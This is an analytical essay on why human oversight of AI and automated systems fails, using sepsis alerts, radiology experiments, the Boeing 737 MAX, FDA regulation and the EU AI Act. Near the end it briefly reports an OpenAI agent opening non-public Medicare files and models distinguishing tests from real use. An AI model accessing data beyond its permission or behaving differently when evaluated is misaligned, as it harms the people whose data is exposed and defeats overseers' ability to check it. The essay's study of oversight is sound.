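
Suppose the treatment has serious side effects and makes sense only when the chance of disease is at least 25%. A clinician who believes the 47% figure will treat all 159 patients with alerts, 147 of them unnecessarily. Her decision would be right if her figures were correct, though an observer might say that she trusts the program too much.

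Ignoring the alerts would be a mistake too. An alert raises the chance of disease from 2% to 7.5%, which is easily enough to justify walking to the bed or repeating a cheap test. A colleague who dismisses every alert because nearly all are false will be right 92% of the time but will miss all 12 ill patients the program found.

The absence of an alert is harder to judge. A patient without an alert has a 1.0% chance of disease, lower than the 2.4% the clinician expects, because the disease is rare on her ward. The program misses 40% of ill patients, twice as many as she thinks, but she could easily conclude from the low chance of disease that the absence of an alert is very reliable. Most of the reassurance comes from the low prevalence, since the absence of an alert only lowers the chance from 2% to 1%.

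This matters most for the patients who already worry her. Say she examines a man and puts his chance of disease at 30%, and the program has raised no alert. By her figures, the lack of an alert should lower that chance to about 9%, but by the true figures it falls only to about 17%. Both calculations assume that the program errs as often on patients like him as on others. If it tends to miss the same unusual cases that make a doctor suspicious, the real chance is higher than 17%.

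The analyst should ask the clinician how many of 100 patients without an alert have the disease, and separately how many of 100 patients with the disease get no alert. A clinician can answer the first question almost perfectly and be far off on the second.

She is unlikely to learn the second answer from experience, because a missed case on the ward looks like any other patient who got worse. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 92 ill patients. At 2% prevalence, it would have to follow about 4,600 patients to find them, including all those without an alert.

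### The sepsis alert that changed

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside researchers tested how well the model told high-risk patients from low-risk ones and found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. At the worst site, it did slightly worse than guessing. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports that several Epic models also performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own.

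A clinician who relied on the developer's figures in those years probably trusted the alert too much. One who read the outside studies but nothing since may now trust it too little, because Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is a different kind of model, which uses local training data and a newer definition of sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that the case definition strongly affects how well a sepsis model appears to perform, so the old and new figures are hard to compare.

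*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running both versions on the same patients. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. This time the results were close to Epic's own, which were 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases, and found large differences in what an alert meant.

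| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Risk score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Chance of sepsis after an alert | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Chance of sepsis without an alert | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

A doctor who moved from Oregon to Michigan would have to halve her estimate of how likely an alert is to be correct, even though the product has the same name. She would also have to relearn the scores, because a score of 20 is above the threshold in one hospital and below it in the other. If she assumed that alerts are unreliable where disease is rare, she would be misled about MetroHealth, which has the lowest prevalence but whose alerts are more likely to be correct than Michigan's because its specificity is much higher.

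The time span also makes a large difference. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Of the scores above the threshold, 13% to 26% were followed by sepsis at some point in the hospital stay, but only 2% to 4% were followed by it within four hours. A nurse who thinks an alert means "soon" and a doctor who thinks it means "at some point this week" can disagree about the same patient even if both read the screen correctly.

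Clinicians also need to know which version they have. Epic told the researchers that, in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

The first version also counted antibiotic orders among its signs of sepsis, which could mislead clinicians. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, and the score then goes up, part of the increase comes from her own suspicion, so she would be wrong to treat it as a second opinion. The second version seems to add more. At the four sites, its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

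### What silence means

A sepsis alert can fail to fire for reasons unrelated to the patient's risk. On Epic's recommendation, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet, because these scores vary too much. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up from 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30.1% in Michigan. To clinicians, however, these are patients with sepsis whom the alert did not warn about. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity in Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

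Hospitals may also suppress repeated alerts to avoid overwhelming staff. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocks further alerts for eight hours after the first. With such a rule, the lack of a new alert in the seventh hour does not mean that the risk has fallen. A doctor who starts her shift in the sixth hour may not know there was an alert.

Whether a language model mentions a finding also depends on what the user asked. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything of clinical significance, four language models mentioned the second finding nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude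 Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

The models completed the requested nodule work-up in 91% of cases, and a doctor who checked such a report against her request would have found nothing wrong with it. Larger models were not reliably better at reporting the second finding. In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, GPT-5 left it out of every valid response to a narrow request, though only nine of its responses to the work-up request could be compared. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in 83% to 96% of cases, even when the request was narrow. A clinician who had learned from one of these models what to infer when a report mentions no second finding would be badly wrong about the other.

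A doctor may expect a model to report a collapsed lung even when asked about something else, because a colleague who noticed one would surely mention it. People often carry over expectations of this kind from humans to language models, as Vafa and colleagues found with simpler tasks. But colleagues can also miss findings they weren't asked about. Shin recalls a well-known experiment in which 83% of radiologists who were looking for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan. In another, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

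Shin's evidence is limited because the scenarios were artificial, other language models judged the answers, and the work comes from a single author. It also shows only what the models leave out, not whether doctors expect the omission. An analyst could test doctors' expectations with a written case. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* used three such cases to study how clinicians evaluate decisions made with AI support. The analyst could show doctors a model's report on a nodule and the request that produced it, then ask how likely the report would be to mention a collapsed lung if the scan showed one. A doctor who answers "almost certain" for GPT-4o would overestimate the likelihood by about 90 percentage points.

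If a doctor fails to act because the software gave no alert, her mistake counts as an error of omission. The term applies whether she believes the software reports everything important or knows it doesn't and forgets to check for herself.

### Models that are wrong about one kind of patient

A model can also be systematically biased, meaning that it is consistently wrong about a particular group of patients. For example, it might learn to diagnose pneumonia in almost everyone over 80. Clinicians who know this can discount its advice for those patients and use it for the rest.

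Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians cope with such models in an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They judged two cases alone, then six with advice from an AI model that was systematically biased in three of the six. Half the participants also saw explanations, which were images marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

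| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations reduced that loss by only about 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased.

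That figure suggests a very basic error in the participants' process model. Someone who has never heard of a type of failure has no reason to look for it, and will probably mistake a strange image for a technical detail. The figure does not prove that ignorance caused the drop. Showing that would require comparing participants who knew about such bias with those who did not, on the same cases. If both groups lost 11 points, teaching people that bias exists would be of little use.

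Automation bias explains part of this result well. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had contrary information in front of them and largely failed to use it. A defender of the process-model explanation can reply that an image is contrary information only to someone who knows how to read it. A clinician can recognize a highlighted bone as a sign of error if she knows that the highlighting shows the basis of the diagnosis and that bone density should have no part in it.

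The harm may also have little to do with automation. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received wrong advice on chest X-rays did about 40% worse than those who received correct advice. The effect was similar whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. If people follow bad advice equally from both, a special tendency to trust machines cannot explain the harm.

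Explanations have added little in other work on medical imaging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the researchers added a map of the image regions behind the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the first increase may come from a second look at the scans.

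### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Most of the mistakes so far have involved trusting AI too much, but the largest experiment of this kind with practising radiologists found that they trusted it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each condition. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

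Seeing the AI's predictions made no difference to the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, moving their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's. Having the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their answers by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Probabilities are easiest to combine as odds, so that a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Their best-fitting model is roughly:

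odds after seeing the AI = (odds from own reading)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

Someone who combined two independent sources perfectly would have an exponent of 1 for both. If a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and then sees a prediction that should multiply the odds by 8, the correct odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, or a 67% chance. With the exponents from the experiment, she ends up at about 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

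The radiologists did worse with the AI than without it on some cases, particularly when its prediction was not close to zero or one. Giving the AI's advice too little weight could not have caused this by itself, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still benefits from advice. The researchers trace the result to a second mistake, which they call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their opinions overlap, but the radiologists combined them as if they came from separate sources.

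Suppose 15% of patients have a certain condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that prediction is a reason to be more suspicious than usual. But the radiologist has already seen an obvious shadow on the patient's lung. Suppose that among patients with such a shadow, the AI usually gives about 70% to those who have the condition and about 30% to those who don't. The 30% prediction should then make her less suspicious. If she forgets that the AI was looking at the same shadow, she becomes more suspicious instead. The real radiologists did something similar. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the evidence would have lowered them.

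Agarwal and colleagues grouped the assessments by what their theory predicts, and measured how much further the radiologists' estimates were from the specialists' verdict with the AI than without it.

| What a radiologist who ignores the overlap would do | Share of assessments | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Move in the right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Move in the right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
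| Move in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.002, compared with an average error of around 0.22. The AI appears to have had no effect on average because large gains and losses cancelled out.

This result counts against explaining poor oversight by automation bias, the tendency to lean too heavily on the machine. The AI was better than most of the radiologists, so they would have gained more from it if they had leaned on it heavily. Instead, they gave its evidence about 0.26 of the weight it deserved and their own reading nearly full weight. A hospital that diagnosed automation bias and warned them to be more sceptical would probably make the neglect worse. An inspector who looked only at the cases where the AI's middling prediction led a radiologist astray would see what looks like automation bias, even though the radiologists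 underuse the AI in general.

Individual radiologists differed from the average. Some gave the AI much more weight than others, and 48% of all the radiologists did better with it. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

Agarwal and colleagues do not settle whether the pattern comes from faulty reasoning or from sound reasoning with a wrong mental model of the AI. Several details count against the simplest version of the second explanation. Before they started, the participants read about the AI's accuracy, saw its output for fifty example patients and had to pass a comprehension test. They knew that it used only the X-ray. At the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. The participants combined the evidence badly even though they could have stated the relevant facts, which looks more like a fault in how they processed information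 than a false belief.

Clinicians' false beliefs about themselves might still explain the neglect. A radiologist who overestimates her own accuracy will reasonably give less weight to a second reader. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. An analyst should therefore ask clinicians to estimate their own error rate as well as the program's. Asking how often they and the program make the same mistakes would show what they believe about the overlap, which asking only about the program's accuracy would not.

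Hospitals could also stop asking radiologists to combine the AI's opinion with their own. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the participants behaved, it would be best to leave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI. The calculation depends on CheXpert and on these radiologists, so a hospital with a newer program would have to repeat it. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the physician Eric Topol made a related proposal in an editorial that the Radiological Society of North America summarised (RSNA, 2025).

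### When clinicians have no time

Many doctors would object that they understand the software well enough but have no time to check it. Gitau makes a similar argument about laboratories that examine bone marrow, where specialists do demanding work under time pressure and an approved program carries authority. People are most likely to accept a wrong answer under these conditions. The essay gives no data on how often this happens, but few people who have worked on a busy ward will doubt that it does.

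Lack of time cannot explain most of the radiologists' mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit, and the participants spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, taking about 4% longer when they had the AI's prediction. Most worked for companies that paid them by the case, which gave them a reason to hurry. But the radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group, who received no payment, performed about equally well, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

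A manager's wrong belief about how often alerts are right can be one reason a ward's staff lack time to check them. Suppose it takes ten minutes to examine a patient after an alert. A manager who expects 47% of alerts to be right will allow about 21 minutes of staff time for every ill patient found. At the ward's true rate of 7.5%, finding each one takes more than two hours. If the manager sets staffing by the number of ill patients found, the ward gets about 4 hours for its 12 ill patients, but checking all 159 alerts takes 26.5 hours, so the staff will start to skip some.

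More time would help with alerts. A clinician who has ten minutes for each will find the 12 ill patients even if she is wrong about how many to expect. More time would help less with patients the program doesn't flag. If she believes that no alert means no disease, she will spend the extra minutes on other patients, because she has no reason to examine the eight ill patients the program missed. The same goes for a doctor who reads a language model's tidy report on a nodule and does not suspect that it leaves anything out.

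A hospital could test the objection. It could give one group of clinicians more time per patient, a second the ward's true figures for patients with and without alerts, a third both, and a fourth neither, then compare how many ill patients each group finds with and without an alert. If the first group does better than the fourth but the second does not, the doctors are right and the hospital should hire more staff. If extra time helps only the clinicians who also have the figures, they needed the figures to know where to use it.

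## Check the beliefs of regulators and managers

Regulators and senior managers seldom see the process they control. They approve, audit and suspend products based on documents, test results and incident reports, many of which the product's maker wrote. The picture they form is a process model in the same sense as a driver's, but it covers every copy of the product, and officials may rely on it for years without reviewing it.

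### What it means for an organisation to hold a belief

An agency has no mind, so the phrase "the regulator believed" needs explaining. Harrington treats each controller in her diagram of US home-test regulation as one person or a collection of people, and the people in a collection can disagree. A writer who says an agency believed a product was safe may mean that most of its staff thought so, that it was described as safe in an official document, or that the person who signed the approval thought so.

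To explain an unsafe control action, an analyst needs to know the assumptions behind that decision. The analyst can ask who had the power to make or block it, what those people had read or heard, and which of their assumptions, if known to be false, would have changed the decision. At the benefits agency, for example, the appeals office knows which suspended households won their appeals, but the agency head, who decides whether to keep using the model, has never seen those results. The results are therefore missing from the process model behind that decision, even though the agency has them on file.

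Agencies write down many of their assumptions before anything goes wrong, so the analyst doesn't always have to infer what officials believed from what they did. But an official may have copied an assumption from the previous approval without thinking about it, so the analyst should still question the people who signed.

Defining an organisation's belief this way can lead an investigator to understate the responsibility of senior officials. They may have deliberately kept bad news from the person who signs, and an investigator who finds only that person's wrong belief would miss this.

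### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented precedent from outside AI. In 2011, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail.

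The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, faulty sensors gave readings that were much too high, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The FAA's staff knew that MCAS existed, but many did not understand what it could do. A main goal of the MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new one without training in a full flight simulator. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older function that also moves the stabiliser, and to use the name MCAS only inside the company. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised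 to do certification work on its behalf agreed.

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and described it as new. In their report, the committee's Democratic staff accept that Boeing gave the FAA such information and that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system. So Boeing's description was accurate in a sense, but it could still give an official the wrong idea of what the software did.

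Boeing also changed MCAS during development. The first design was for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but the revised one could also act at low speed and move the stabiliser much further. FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* quotes the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, who found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision. Key certification engineers and the people who approved the level of pilot training said they did not. So some FAA staff had the information, but it was missing from the process model behind the agency's decisions on certification and pilot training.

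In March 2016, the FAA agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight crew's manual. Boeing had told the agency that the software operated only far outside normal flying conditions, a description that fit the first design better than the revised one. The omission also affected the pilots' process models. The Lion Air accident report, which the committee quotes, says that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its action for ordinary speed trim, although MCAS moves the stabiliser faster.

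Other information never reached the FAA. In a 2012 flight simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing referred to this test repeatedly in internal documents but didn't tell the FAA about it, because no specific rule required it to.

### What the inquiries found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities, found that separate groups within the certification process had received information about MCAS in fragments. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had been fully aware of how MCAS worked, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual design question. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface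 that pilots move with the control column.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found a wrong process model, but emphasized the rules more. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the staff inside Boeing who did certification work for the FAA were not independent enough.

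A decision rule and a wrong belief can therefore contribute to the same failure. If the rules require close review only of what is new, officials' beliefs about what is new determine what else they learn. An official who thinks MCAS is a small change to speed trim has no reason to ask for the details that would correct that belief.

A flawed process model explains the certification better than it explains why the aircraft kept flying between the crashes. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash, but it did not mention MCAS. Three days later, Boeing sent airlines a message that did. By the second crash, 132 days after the first, some officials knew much more about the software than they had in 2016. Those officials may still have had a flawed process model, wrongly believing that pilots who knew about MCAS could deal with it. Or they may instead have understood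 the danger and accepted it until Boeing had a repair ready.

In both decisions, the FAA's staff relied too heavily on a company's account of its own product. Regulators had this problem long before they had computers. Automation bias does not help explain the FAA's part in either decision, because no automated system had recommended that it approve the aircraft.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, faces the same difficulty with many more products. Harrington uses the FDA to illustrate her four classes of scenario. In her example, the unsafe control action is that the FDA does not audit a manufacturer whose devices perform below the required standard. The example isn't about AI, but it applies easily to a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

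| Class | Harrington's scenario | The same scenario for the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| One | Performance reports correctly show the problem, but the FDA does not order an audit | The reports show many missed cases on portable X-ray machines, but officials believe that few hospitals use the program with them |
| Two | The reports do not adequately show the problem | The manufacturer reports one average for all hospitals, which hides the poor results on portable machines |
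| Three | The FDA orders an audit, but none takes place | The order goes to an office that has no inspector who can test software |
| Four | The FDA audits the manufacturer, which continues to produce unsafe devices | The manufacturer agrees to correct the program, but goes on supplying the old version to some hospitals |

Harrington then works through a second unsafe control action, in which the FDA acts too late against the manufacturer of a home test that has given a series of wrong results. She develops five explanations in full:

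- Officials have an outdated picture of how people use the test. Patients under pressure to get a particular result have found and shared ways to produce it.
- Users have reported bad results, but every test gives some wrong answers, so officials wait for an investigation to show whether there are too many. Meanwhile, more faulty tests reach the market.
- Doctors don't send reports. A doctor who finds that a home test was wrong doesn't have to tell the FDA, may not know which product the patient used, and may suspect that the patient used it incorrectly.
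- The agency is concentrating on approving more devices.
- The federal government has told the agency to hold back.

Only the first explanation starts from an outdated belief. The second and third involve ambiguous or missing feedback, which can give officials a wrong belief but can also leave them aware that they are uncertain. In the last two, officials could understand the test accurately and still act too late. The list doesn't show how often each possibility occurs, but it does show that an analyst who starts by suspecting a wrong belief should expect to find other kinds of explanation too.

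### When approval evidence differs from use

Each of the first three explanations, including the outdated picture of use, becomes more of a problem when the device contains AI. For example, a manufacturer may test the X-ray program as a second reader, with a radiologist examining every image first. A busy hospital may then use it to sort the queue, leaving unflagged images until the next morning. The program is as accurate as before, but a missed case now delays treatment. Officials who know only how the manufacturer tested it will underestimate the harm.

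The patients and equipment can also differ. The sepsis alert that Wong and colleagues studied was twice as likely to be right in Oregon as in Michigan, so a regulator who knew only the national average would misjudge its reliability in both states.

Ambiguous reports are hard to interpret even when they are all true. Suppose the X-ray program reads a million images a year and 10,000 of them show a collapsed lung. It found 90% of such cases in the manufacturer's tests, so officials expect it to miss 1,000 a year. In use, it finds only 75% and misses 2,500. Doctors report one miss in every 100, so the regulator receives 25 reports. An official who believes that doctors report one miss in 40 would expect 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25 reports if the program worked as well as it did in the tests. The number of reports matches her expectation because she overestimates both the share of cases the program finds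 and the share of misses doctors report, and the two errors cancel out.

More reports would not solve the problem unless she knew what share of misses doctors report. She would need a figure that does not depend on complaints, for example from having specialists reread a random sample of images.

Doctors have little reason to report more faults. A radiologist who notices that the program missed something can correct her own report and move on to the next patient. Harrington points out that many clinicians think patients' questions and test results are more important than reports about technology. A doctor who reports a fault and is sent for retraining because of "user error" is less likely to report the next one.

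Harrington also describes how two agencies came to share responsibility for medical software. The FDA regulated devices such as stethoscopes and blood pressure cuffs for years before they contained computers. As digital medical records spread, the federal government created another agency to regulate health information technology. Many devices now contain software, and the two agencies' responsibilities overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. If the X-ray program runs inside a hospital's record system, officials at each agency may believe the other is checking it. The teams that tested the Titan/Centaur software made the same kind of mistake about one another.

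The FDA has begun to look for better feedback. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that covers the whole life of a product, including how manufacturers monitor its performance after sale. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure how well AI-enabled devices perform in real use. Officials who ask that question evidently know that they lack information, which is safer than believing that a product still performs as it did in its approval tests. But they can't learn from either step alone how accurate any particular device is in hospitals today.

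### What regulators believe about overseers

When regulators approve a system that depends on human supervision, they also rely on beliefs about the supervisor. According to the House committee, one cause of the 737 MAX disaster was faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. An official who fully understood MCAS could still wrongly approve it if she thought any trained crew would stop it in time.

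Good evidence for such beliefs is scarce. According to Airliner Watch (2023), a later review by the Department of Transportation found that the FAA "lacks quantifiable human factors data". Data the agency did try to collect may have been skewed. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after both crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. The FAA's review (2022) lists flight crews' recognition and response among the safety issues, alongside technical ones such as the single sensor and the repeated commands. Engineers need data about people to judge how a crew would respond, even though they can test a sensor without it.

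Legislators may be making the same kind of mistake about AI. The policy scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies assume people can supervise algorithms effectively, though evidence suggests they cannot. Requiring a human overseer then does harm as well as failing to help, because it reassures the public about a faulty algorithm and lets the agency and the supplier blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

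In control terms, Green argues that legislators have a wrong process model of the overseer. Part of his evidence concerns automation bias, so automation bias and the legislators' flawed model can both help explain the same failure. A caseworker might follow a bad recommendation because of automation bias, while the legislators who relied on her to catch it were wrong about what caseworkers can do.

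One reply is that the evidence concerns particular people doing particular tasks. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study coped badly with a biased model, but nearly half of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did better with AI, and players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned when to overrule the AI. People can oversee some systems if they have the right information. This limits Green's conclusion but supports his proposal, because an agency would need to test whether people can oversee its own system.

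A second reply is that overseers are useful for more than catching errors. A claimant can explain to a caseworker that her payslip includes a one-off bonus, and a named official can answer for a decision in court. Green could accept this and still object to a law that promises protection from errors, because someone who listens well to claimants may be no better than anyone else at noticing when a score is wrong.

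A legal duty may also help create the conditions for good oversight if it requires companies to supply information and controls that they would otherwise leave out.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known duty of this kind. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires their developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things:

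1. Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation.
2. Stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation or stop it.

The article thus treats a wrong process model and automation bias as separate dangers. The first requirement concerns the overseer's beliefs about the system, and the second concerns her knowledge of her own habits. The third concerns processing information, and the last two concern having a control action available. An inspector could use the list to ask which part of the oversight failed.

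An inspector can check the first requirement by asking an overseer to predict which cases the system will get wrong. The second, staying aware of a tendency, is much harder to measure, and someone who can define automation bias may still give in to it. The article also does not mention automation neglect, the opposite tendency, which a warning about automation bias could make worse.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of false matches. If the same blurred photographs fool both of them, the figure could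 be as high as 20%, the same as with one checker. A legislator who assumes that two checks are always far safer than one has a wrong process model of the checkers.

The article partly addresses Green's concern, because it makes developers responsible for what the overseer can see and do. But it does not itself require the experimental evidence he wants, showing that overseers catch errors.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. A manager who reads an older summary of the Act could easily believe the duties are already in force.

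### Late and partial reports about frontier AI

Regulators of the most capable AI systems often learn about an incident only after the developer has found it and decided to report it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

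Officials had no reason during those 84 days to think that an AI agent had been in the files, unless the government's own systems had recorded the access and someone had noticed. If a minister had asked them in July, they could have given an honest but false answer. At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew. A rule requiring companies to report promptly could have shortened only the remaining delay, which was 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

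The reports regulators receive are not a representative sample of incidents. Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents in a year and detects eight, while another has 40 and detects four. If both report everything they find, the regulator hears of eight incidents at the first company and four at the second. An official who treats these figures as a measure of danger will audit the wrong company, much as the benefits manager misread the number of successful appeals. Victims can fill gaps in the reports, as Hugging Face did by announcing the July attack, but only if they notice the incident.

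Tests before release have become a less reliable substitute for reports. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma also makes it difficult to judge a regulator afterwards. An official who takes the lack of reports as proof that nothing has happened holds a false belief, but one who knows that her evidence is thin and decides to wait does not, even if waiting turns out badly. Both may make the same decision, so an investigator would need their notes or emails to tell them apart.

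### Managers who plan for the wrong error rate

A manager who introduces an AI system has to decide how many people will check its work and how many cases each must finish. Both decisions depend on how often the manager thinks the system is wrong. If that estimate is too low, the staff won't have time to correct all the errors, and the manager may never find out.

Suppose the program that reads payslips at the benefits agency processes 400 files a day. Checking a file takes 3 minutes, and correcting a wrong one takes another 20. The manager expects 5% of the files to be wrong, but 15% are.

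| | What the manager expects | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong files | 20 | 60 |
| Time to check all 400 files | 1,200 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Time to correct the wrong ones | 400 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Total | 1,600 minutes | 2,400 minutes |

The manager provides 1,600 minutes of staff time. If the caseworkers check every file, they have 400 minutes left, which is enough to correct 20 of the 60 wrong files, so they let the other 40 through. The manager's weekly report shows 20 corrections for every 400 files, or 5%, as planned. The correction rate cannot go much higher because the staffing was based on 5%. The manager reads the rate as a measure of the program's accuracy, but it mostly measures how much time the caseworkers had.

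The caseworkers could also give each file the time it needs and approve the rest unread. A file takes an average of 3 + 0.15 × 20 = 6 minutes, so they would get through about 267 of the 400 and find about 40 wrong ones. The report would show an error rate of 10%, which is still too low but high enough to make an attentive manager ask questions. The manager would learn more if the caseworkers openly missed part of their quota.

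The caseworkers know what is happening, but they may not say so. Harrington explains that employees who expect punishment for departing from procedure will hide their workarounds, even those they need to meet management's targets. Management then cannot tell when the work has become unsafe. She also notes that people in an understaffed organisation rarely have time to improve how they work, even when doing so would save time later. They also often see less of the supervisors who could change things.

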